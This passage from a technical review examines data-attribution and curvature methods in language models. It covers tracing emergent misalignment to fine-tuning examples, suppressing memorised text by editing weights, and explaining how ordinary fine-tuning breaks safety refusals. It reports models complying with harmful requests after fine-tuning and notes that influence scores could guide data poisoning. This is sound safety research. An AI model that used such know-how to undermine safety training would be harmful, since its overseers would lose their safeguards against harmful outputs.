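Each rate comes from 800 replies, so sampling alone could explain the difference between EK-FAC and random removal. EK-FAC removed more of the harmful examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Paulo and colleagues got a different result in a similar test, which mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and EK-FAC made more mistakes. Even so, filtering with EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment. The studies used different data and attribution targets, and neither shows why their results differ. When harmful examples are easy to recognise, asking a language model to read the data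 is a strong alternative.

Filtering had even less effect on ordinary behaviour. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 general examples and tried to remove habits such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. With every method, removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples generally worked no better than removing examples at random. The exception was refusal of harmful requests, where probes and the language-model judge worked best.

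Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the influence prediction more directly. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by EK-FAC scores computed from the log-probabilities of 300 suitable refusals, and selected 1,600 from each end. According to the scores, either giving more weight to the "helpful" end or deleting the "harmful" end should increase abstention. In four models with one to seven billion parameters, neither change did so reliably, and some effects were in the opposite direction. Changing the number of examples or their weight did not produce a consistent trend either.

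Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the data. Dai and colleagues removed the same share in their grammar experiments, and there the influence rankings did predict the losses, so the small share alone doesn't explain the failure. One difference is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while a model that is about to be fine-tuned may already have the behaviour. Rosser and Lee suspect this is why their filters failed, since training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits they studied. The ranking claim therefore has good support for large groups of examples in some narrow fine-tuning datasets, but little for general assistant training.

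### Why success with rewriting does not confirm the estimate

Luo and colleagues then kept the selected prompts but replaced the replies with refusals. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
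| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing the replies with compliant ones had the opposite effect. Replacing replies to the selected prompts had a larger effect than replacing replies to random ones, so the choice of prompts mattered. But this doesn't confirm the influence estimate, which predicts the effect of giving the original reply more or less weight, not of replacing it.

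Let I(x, y) be the influence on abstention of prompt x with reply y. Replacing y with a new reply y′ removes one example and adds another, so to first order it changes abstention by

[I(x, y′) − I(x, y)] / N

for N training examples. The ranking uses only I(x, y). Suppose one example has a score of 2 and another has −2, and both would score 5 if their replies were refusals. Rewriting raises abstention in both cases, by 3/N and 7/N. If the original scores had the wrong signs, rewriting would still raise abstention in both cases, whereas deleting the supposedly harmful example would now lower it. Rewriting can therefore succeed even when the estimate is wrong about whether an example helps or harms.

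A large score, whether positive or negative, does seem to identify prompts related to the behaviour. Luo and colleagues found a higher proportion of unanswerable questions at both ends of the ranking than in the dataset as a whole. Selecting examples by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, was also among the most effective ways to choose which ones to rewrite. Rankings from the smallest model usually gave better targets for the other three models than random selection did.

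The contrast was similar for safety. OLMo 2 7B originally had a safety score of 0.84 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Deleting examples from either end of the ranking gave 0.83, and deleting random examples gave 0.81. Rewriting the replies in the "helpful" examples as statements of willingness to comply lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. Rewriting the "helpful" examples' replies as refusals raised the score only to 0.86 and made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Influence scores might therefore help people choose which replies to edit, but also which to poison.

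### Does curvature improve the ranking?

In the bad-advice experiments, EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity. Besides leaving out curvature, Paulo and colleagues' version of gradient similarity ignores the length of each gradient and compresses the gradients with a random projection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. Luo and colleagues made a closer comparison, between EK-FAC and the plain dot product of gradients. In OLMo 2 1B, rewriting the examples chosen with EK-FAC produced larger and more lasting changes than rewriting those chosen by the dot product. This result favours using curvature, but it covers only rewriting in a single model.

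Probes work without curvature or gradients. Kowal and colleagues derive them from their concept-based influence function in a series of simplifications. Let J_test and J_train be the derivatives of the chosen layer's activations with respect to the weights, for the test reply and the training example, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. The influence of the training example on v·a is then

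−vᵀ J_test H⁻¹ J_trainᵀ g

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. First replace H with the identity matrix, then replace J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity too. What remains is −v·g, which measures how strongly the example pushes its own activations along v. Next, replace −g with the difference between the activations for the training reply and those for the model's own reply to the same prompt. This gives a method called projection difference. Dropping the model's own reply leaves the vector filter, v·a, now computed on the training example.

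| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is thus about 20 times faster than the full calculation, even excluding the time to estimate the curvature. But the derivation doesn't bound the error of any step, and the second step discards all information about how the two examples share weights. Kowal and colleagues call the probes first-order approximations, but they also conclude from the correlations between scores that gradient methods and probes measure different kinds of influence.

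They tested the methods on datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and mathematics, in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, concept influence filtered best on all four. The probes were competitive for opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on wrong answers to mathematics problems. This is a serious weakness for emergent misalignment, where the training topic can be very different from the harmful behaviour.

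Probes did well on more realistic data. Kowal and colleagues trained another Qwen model on a public collection of human-written conversations, a few per cent of which were toxic. Trained on all the data, the model scored 67 for following instructions and 2.3 out of 100 for "evil". Trained on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest, it also scored 67 for following instructions, but 0.8 for "evil".

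*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. The model refused to write false information about a competitor, but after preference training it complied 95% of the time if the request included "no more than 50 words". Preference training makes the accepted reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Goodfire built a probe from 150 such prompts by averaging the difference in activations between the harmful replies after preference training and the refusals before it. It then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between accepted and rejected replies matched the probe.

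Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many pairs had the wrong label, though performance in mathematics fell slightly. Removing all replies from four of the 20 language models that generated the data reduced it by 84%. A gradient-based method and a language-model judge did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs, but worse when it removed 30,000. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. These results show that attribution can be useful without curvature, but they don't test curvature itself, because the gradient method did not use EK-FAC.

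The evidence that curvature improves rankings for misalignment is weak. The gain over simpler gradient methods is small or specific to rewriting, and whether a probe or a gradient works better depends more on the data than on the accuracy of the Hessian.

### Do the selected examples explain the behaviour?

Paulo and colleagues say they found no convincing explanation for why some examples contribute more to misalignment than others. In one of the most influential examples they list, the assistant advises someone returning to work to claim they had been undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, it recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Highly influential advice tended to be more obviously wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Retraining changed misalignment less when a language model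 selected examples by such qualities than when examples were selected by influence score.

Overconfidence also appears in *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026), which attributed misalignment to individual tokens instead of whole examples. Masud and Parvez measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each token in the training replies, then fine-tuned again while ignoring the loss on the tokens with the largest increases. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the important tokens seemed to have more to do with confident phrasing than with medical vocabulary. The attribution method uses neither gradients nor curvature.

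Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model learned during pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found activation directions that could induce or suppress misalignment, and used data attribution to trace them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did, so the format of the text seems to matter as well as its subject.

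*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the persona explanation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions whose representations in the original model were closer to the average of the training data. The rank correlation between this distance and harm averaged −0.73. Influence scores do not settle the dispute, because they estimate how much an example contributes to harmful answers, not what the model learned from it.

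## Does the curvature of the loss reveal what a network has learned?

Influence functions use the curvature of the loss to trace a behaviour back to training examples. Other researchers have studied the curvature itself, hoping that the shape of the loss around a trained network's weights shows whether the network learned general patterns or memorised its data.

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little in any direction, and sharp if it rises steeply in some direction. The most common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks at flat minima do better on new data. The weights at a flat minimum don't have to be specified precisely, so the network has a short description, and a network with a short description is less likely to have fitted noise. Nitish Keskar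 and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they linked the poor test results of large-batch training to sharper minima.

### The same function can be flat or sharp

The best-known objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A model with two weights is enough to show it. The model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it has one training example, with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

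L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. At each minimum, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²) and eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂².

| Weights | Output for input x | Largest eigenvalue | Its eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | (0.01, 1.00) |

The second minimum is 50 times sharper than the first, but the two models give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. Dinh and colleagues prove that this also happens in networks with ReLU activations, where any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had measured flatness by the volume of the surrounding region of low loss. By that definition, every minimum of these networks is infinitely flat, because the region has infinite volume. Dinh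 and colleagues could not find a similar flaw in one of Keskar's measures, which is based on the largest increase in loss within a random subspace.

Sharpness could still be a useful guide to the networks that training produces, even though the objection rules it out as a complete explanation of generalisation. Training favours some equivalent minima over others. Weight decay, for example, penalises w₁² + w₂², which equals the sharpness in this model, so it favours (1, 1). *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that rescaling the weights changes the gradient as arbitrarily as it changes the sharpness, yet gradient descent is still useful.

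### Fisher lengths survive a rescaling, but eigenvectors do not

The Fisher matrix has the same problem as the Hessian. If the model's output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the squared error is the negative log-probability of the target up to a constant, and the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at these minima. Raising w₁ by 1% changes the product by 0.01 at both minima, so both steps have a Fisher length of 0.01. In Euclidean terms, the step from 10 to 10.1 at the second minimum is ten times longer than the step from 1 to 1.01 at the first.

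Each eigenvalue is the squared Fisher length of a step of Euclidean length 1 along its eigenvector. Rescaling the weights preserves Fisher lengths but changes Euclidean lengths, so it changes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. For example, the top eigenvector at (1, 1) is (0.71, 0.71). The rescaling moves (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and turns this eigenvector into the step (7.1, 0.071), which is almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector at the new point and points nearly along the flat direction.

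A change of coordinates with derivative matrix K turns F into KᵀFK, which is guaranteed to have the same eigenvalues only if K is a rotation or reflection. The number of zero eigenvalues stays the same under any invertible change. But even a zero eigenvalue may reveal nothing about what the model learned. The one in the example exists only because the model uses two weights where one would be enough. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about shallow networks, where some of the flatness comes from the way the weights represent a function.

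Eigenvalues can be defined consistently if one states the rule for measuring the size of a weight change and transforms that rule along with the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues, who showed that such quantities then stay the same. One still has to choose the rule, and Chentsov's theorem does not settle that choice for weights.

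### Do flatter networks do better on new data?

Adaptive sharpness deals with the rescaling problem by measuring each weight's change relative to the size of that weight. Near a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of its two weights. In the two-weight model, all four entries become 1 at both minima, so the adaptive sharpness is 2 at each.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether this repair makes sharpness predict generalization. They compared networks only with others that had the same architecture and training set.

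| Networks | Relation between adaptive sharpness and error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful relation on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on three altered versions of it |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | rank correlation of at most 0.04 |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the measure |
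| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | no strong positive relation, and −0.68 for one measure |

The BERT models, which differed only in their random seeds, are the most relevant to behaviour. All did about equally well on ordinary test questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but on one set of harder questions, accuracy in the pool they came from ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness did not separate the models that had learned a sound rule from those that had not. Among the ResNets, sharpness predicted test error within groups trained with the same data augmentation, but not across groups.

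Curvature also falls as a classifier becomes more confident, even if its decisions stay the same. A binary classifier with a single weight w and input 1 has curvature p(1 − p), where p is its probability for the correct label. The curvature is 0.105 at w = 2 and 0.000045 at w = 10, so the loss is over 2,000 times flatter at the larger weight, although both classifiers make the same decisions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried normalising the logits to remove this effect, and sharpness still did not predict error. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead combines sharpness with the size of the weights, and the larger weight would count against the classifier with w = 10.

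Different kinds of data may also need different measures of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a simple linear model in which average sharpness, suitably rescaled, equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and worst-case sharpness equals the size of the largest coefficient. The sum is a good guide when the true solution has few nonzero coefficients, and the largest coefficient is better when the true solution has many coefficients of similar size. They conclude that no measure of sharpness works for every dataset.

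Later researchers have looked for better invariants. An attention layer uses its query and key matrices only through a product, W_qW_kᵀ, so multiplying W_q by any invertible matrix and adjusting W_k to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged. Adaptive sharpness accounts for simple rescaling but not for these more general changes. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) define a "geodesic" sharpness that treats all such equivalent weights as a single point. It correlated with generalisation more strongly than any earlier measure they knew of. But the measures they compared had negative correlations on ImageNet, the strongest being −0.71, and positive ones on MNLI, up to 0.38, so using sharpness to predict performance on a new task would first require knowing which sign to expect.

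*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how unevenly the curvature is spread over the Hessian's eigenvalues. It reports that this measure correlates strongly with generalisation, and that penalising it during training gives better results than other methods that seek flat minima. Such methods often improve test accuracy, which shows that training for robustness to weight changes can help, but not that the flatter of two finished networks will generalise better.

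### The learning rate sets the sharpness

The optimiser partly determines sharpness, which is one reason to distrust sharpness as evidence about learning. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a weight that is off by e has gradient λe, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the error to (1 − ηλ)e. The error shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.05, this limit is 40. Gradient descent can therefore settle at (1, 1) in the two-weight model but not at (10, 0.1), where each step would flip the sign of a small error and make it four times larger.

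*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that ordinary networks do not stay within this limit, although traditional theory assumes that the learning rate keeps them there. When each step uses the whole training set, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function with the same behaviour and explained why training on it ends with the sharpness just below 2/η. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness initially rises only if the level at which it would stabilise is higher than its starting value.

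If two networks train with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 and both reach the edge of stability, their final sharpness will be about 200 and 100 respectively. This difference comes from the learning rate, whatever the networks have learned. Adaptive sharpness also tended to fall as the learning rate rose in the CIFAR-10 networks of Andriushchenko and colleagues. This helps explain their CLIP results, where fine-tuning with a high learning rate led to flatter models but damaged features from pretraining that had made the model robust to altered images.

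The 2/η limit applies to the largest eigenvalue when training on the full dataset. Training on small batches may have a similar effect, though it probably does not centre on the sharpness. The other eigenvalues and their directions could still carry information about what the network has learned.

### Why memorised examples are sharp alone but flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked at these directions and found memorisation in the flattest ones. One might have expected it in the most curved directions, because earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharp. The model reproduces the example exactly, and a small change to the relevant weights breaks the reproduction.

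This is because they averaged the curvature over a large sample of text. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 examples, each with its own direction in which the loss on that example has curvature 100 and the loss on the others has none. The loss on every example also has curvature 1 in one shared direction. For a single example, the loss is 100 times more curved in the example's own direction than in the shared one. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature in that direction is only 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the curvature in the shared direction is still 1. Average curvature in a direction therefore depends on how many examples have a loss that curves in that direction, as well as on how sharply each loss curves.

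Averaging dilutes the curvature of individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues describe this curvature as largely cancelling, but Fisher curvature is never negative, so it can't cancel.

### Separating recitation from reasoning

The team estimated K-FAC's activation and gradient matrices from about 20 million tokens, drawing the labels from the model's own predictions. Each K-FAC direction pairs an eigenvector of one matrix with an eigenvector of the other, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. The main model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly.

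They first measured how strongly different texts activate these directions in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text, and in the bands between them, the relative response to memorised text fell as curvature rose. Singular vectors of the weight matrix, which can be computed without data, separated the two kinds of text in some layers but without this steady ordering.

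They also trained vision transformers on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. In the last layer, the tenth of directions with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to mislabelled ones. This gap generally grew with weight decay, so it depends on how the network is trained as well as on the data.

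Next they edited the weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of components along the K-FAC directions, kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. With a share of 60% and four components of curvature 50, 30, 15 and 5, they would keep the first two. In OLMo-2 7B they used a share of 60% on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25.

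The table compares this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses labelled examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, and SVD truncation removes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices. The quotes are famous historical ones that the model had memorised, and nobody used them to fit or tune the edits.

| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotes recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
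|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed far more of the unseen quotes than BalancedSubnet did. It also raised perplexity by 20%, or 0.18 nats per token, a considerable drop in quality for a language model. But the vision transformer improved, with accuracy on new images rising from 67.0% to 71.7%. It gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%.

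The edit affected some of the language model's abilities much more than others.

| Task | Original | After the K-FAC edit |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

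Accuracy on logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of its original level, compared with 74% to 86% for facts recalled from memory and 66% to 74% for mathematics. Some of the mathematical errors were confined to the arithmetic. In a problem about counting sheep, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% for naming companies' chief executives and hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

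The activation measurements predicted these losses well. In the edited layers, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions that supplied the relevant fact, and the edit barely changed performance on those questions. Arithmetic problems activated the flat directions more than ordinary text did. The curvature of the average loss therefore contains information about behaviour, although the team checked the activations on only a few tasks.

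### What the edit establishes

Because the edit is an intervention, it provides causal evidence. The original model recites the passages, and the model without the flat components mostly does not, so most of the recitation depends on those components. However, Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

It is less clear that low curvature is the property that matters. SVD truncation, which uses neither gradients nor curvature, suppressed recitation in the 7B model about as well as the K-FAC edit. The K-FAC edit did better in the 1B version of OLMo-2, where it left 27.7% of the quotes intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD truncation, and in the vision transformer, where it recovered more true labels. It also needed some labelled data. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* used known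 memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

General damage could account for part of the effect, because a single wrong token spoils an exact recitation. If an edit made each token wrong 5% of the time, the model would still recite a 48-token passage correctly only 8.5% of the time, while its multiple-choice score might barely change. But general damage can't be the whole explanation, because at that error rate the model would still complete 66% of the quotes correctly, since it had to supply only their last eight tokens. It completed only 16.1%. A more direct check would be to remove randomly chosen components until perplexity rose by the same amount.

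The drop in arithmetic ability has at least two possible explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few inputs use. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't settle which is right. A direction is flat when few of the sampled inputs depend on it, but its curvature doesn't reveal what those inputs use it for. This matters for methods that treat changes in flat directions as safe. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits of a language model to low-curvature directions, to preserve its existing abilities. The OLMo-2 results suggest that such edits could still disturb rare facts or calculations if the sample used to measure curvature contains few examples of them.

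The choice of components also depends on the coordinates of the weights. In the MLP layers of OLMo-2, the network multiplies each output of the "up" matrix by a gate and passes the result to the "down" matrix. Multiplying a row of the up matrix by 10 and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But it makes the gradient at that row's output 10 times smaller, and therefore the curvature for the row's weights 100 times smaller. The edit might then remove components it would otherwise have kept. The result therefore holds for the coordinates that training produces. It seems fairly robust in practice, since similar edits worked in two sizes of language model and in a vision transformer.

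Another Goodfire experiment suggests that Fisher geometry may not be the best way to find a network's mechanisms. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into many simple pieces and then groups the pieces that work together. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* changed only the grouping rule and tested it on a small network with known mechanisms. Grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs (coactivation) recovered those mechanisms better than grouping by Fisher similarity, which Mayner had preregistered as the primary method. Coactivation also did better than K-FAC in a language model with 67 million parameters.

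## Does curvature explain why fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and their customers often fine-tune these models again. The extra training can undo the refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 256 more safety-training examples, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and it complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0% to 72.4%. General knowledge declined less, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falling from 66% to 52% for Llama and from 74% to 71% for Qwen.

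Unlike emergent misalignment, this weakening of safety training happens without any bad examples in the fine-tuning data. One simple explanation is that the data contain no refusals, so the model learns to comply with everything. The curvature explanation is that the path of training on almost any task bends towards changes in the weights that refusals depend on.

### Why a random update should do little harm

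Suppose refusals depend on only a few directions in parameter space. An update in a random direction among n parameters has, on average, k/n of its squared length in any fixed set of k perpendicular directions. For example, suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and 1,000 sensitive directions, each with a Fisher eigenvalue of 2 on safety prompts, and all other eigenvalues are zero. An update of length 1 entirely within the sensitive directions has a predicted KL divergence of 1 nat on those prompts. A random update of the same length averages about 0.0000001 nats.

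*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument but then rejects its assumptions, because real updates are not random and the sensitive directions change as the weights do. The paper proposes that fine-tuning first moves the weights almost perpendicular to those directions, but that the path then curves into them.

### The t⁴ argument

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability a model gives to ideal replies on a set of safety prompts. They assume that the aligned model produces exactly the ideal distribution of replies. The safety lost after a weight change d is then the KL divergence from the old replies to the new ones, averaged over the prompts, so any change in the replies counts as lost safety, even a politer wording of the same refusal. For small d, the lost safety is about ½dᵀFd, where F is the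 Fisher matrix for the safety prompts. In an appendix, they replace the assumption of ideal replies with a weaker one, that the lost safety is at least this large, up to a third-order error.

The sensitive subspace consists of the leading eigenvectors of F, which depend on the coordinates of the weights. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model and H the Hessian of that loss. The argument needs three conditions:

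- Low-rank sensitivity: a few eigenvalues of F are large and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
- Curvature coupling: Hg does have a component there, with a Fisher length of at least γ.

With very small steps, training follows dθ/dt = −g(θ), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Differentiating again gives d²θ/dt² = Hg at the start, so

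θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½t² Hg + O(t³)

The first term barely enters the sensitive subspace. The second enters it with a Fisher length of at least ½γt², and since the safety loss is half the squared Fisher length, it is at least about

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling t therefore multiplies the loss by 16. If g had a sizeable component in the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift would grow in proportion to t and the loss as t², so doubling t would multiply the loss by only 4.

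A model with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when its initial gradient doesn't affect refusal. Both weights start at zero, and the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9. Raising x raises the logit for refusing by the same amount, and y has no effect on it. The fine-tuning loss is −y + xy. At the start, its gradient is (0, −1), so training changes only y. But once y is positive, lowering x also reduces the loss. After a short training time t, y is about t and x is about −½t². Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2, x moves from −0.005 to −0.02, and the KL divergence from the original model on the harmful prompt grows 16-fold, from 0.0000011 to 0.000018 nats.

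### Where the bound breaks down

The error in the formula ½dᵀFd is third order in the length of the whole update, including the part outside the sensitive subspace. That length grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Springer and colleagues subtract this error in their proof but leave it out of the final result.

The toy model shows that this gap matters. Suppose the refusal logit changes by x + ½y² instead of x. The slope of ½y² is zero at the start, so F is the same as before and all three conditions still hold. However, the −½t² from x cancels the ½t² from ½y², so the logit changes by only about t⁴/8. The safety loss then grows as t⁸, far more slowly than the bound allows. To be correct, the theorem would need a further condition on the curvature of the network's outputs.

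The bound also covers only a limited range of t where no such cancellation occurs. If g is not exactly perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, t must be large enough for the t² drift to exceed the linear drift. It must also be small enough for later terms in the expansion to be negligible. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent in infinitesimal steps, whereas most developers use Adam. Springer and colleagues let the sensitive subspace rotate during training, but the resulting correction is also of order t², so the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh it. They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but the derivation shows this only for models that meet the conditions, and whether real models do is an empirical question.

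### Seven datasets and an overlap score

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
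| None | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.38 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 2.68 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 1.77 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.92 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen examples | 3.70 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.94 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

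The chosen Alpaca examples come from an earlier study, which picked them because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Two of the Llama models trained with LoRA scored no higher for harmfulness than the original, although Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased it. Fine-tuning Qwen on harmless school mathematics did almost as much damage as fine-tuning it on bad medical advice.

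They then computed an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. For one weight matrix, the score is

(P ΔW)ᵀ F (P ΔW)

where ΔW is the total change in the matrix, written as a list, and P is a random projection that compresses it to 4,096 numbers. F comes from the gradients of 100 safe replies, compressed in the same way. The score estimates dᵀFd, which is twice the predicted KL divergence.

With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one had clearly higher overlap scores than the three harmless ones. The scores for the chosen Alpaca examples did not stand out, although these examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may be responsible. This exception is serious because the Alpaca examples are the closest match to the original puzzle, whereas a developer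 would have reason to distrust bad medical advice even without an overlap score.

With LoRA, the scores showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect either that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, making the original model's Fisher matrix a poorer guide, or that the score needs second-order terms.

Nobody measured the t⁴ rate, because Springer and colleagues tested the models only after training. One could test it directly by saving the model after each of the first few steps and checking whether the KL divergence on safety prompts grows 16-fold when t doubles. Springer and colleagues also did not measure γ or the initial orthogonality, and they describe the second-order calculation as computationally prohibitive. But Hg is a single vector, which one can estimate by comparing the gradients at two nearby points.

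The overlap score can't show whether an update curved into the sensitive subspace, because it uses only the total weight change. An update that pointed into the subspace from the first step could score just as high. The sudden collapse of refusals is also weak evidence for a steep power law. A model that always picks its most likely opening word will switch from refusing to complying as soon as a compliant opening becomes the most likely, however gradually the probabilities change.

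### Does the score measure direction or size?

One hundred gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so in a 4,096-dimensional space at least 97% of the estimated eigenvalues are zero whatever the true Fisher matrix looks like. The steep fall among the remaining 100 is more informative, because 100 perpendicular gradients of equal length would give equal eigenvalues. It suggests that the gradients for safe replies share a few strong directions, but only a larger sample could show how many directions matter. The gradients are computed from the replies in the dataset instead of the model's own, so this is the empirical Fisher matrix.

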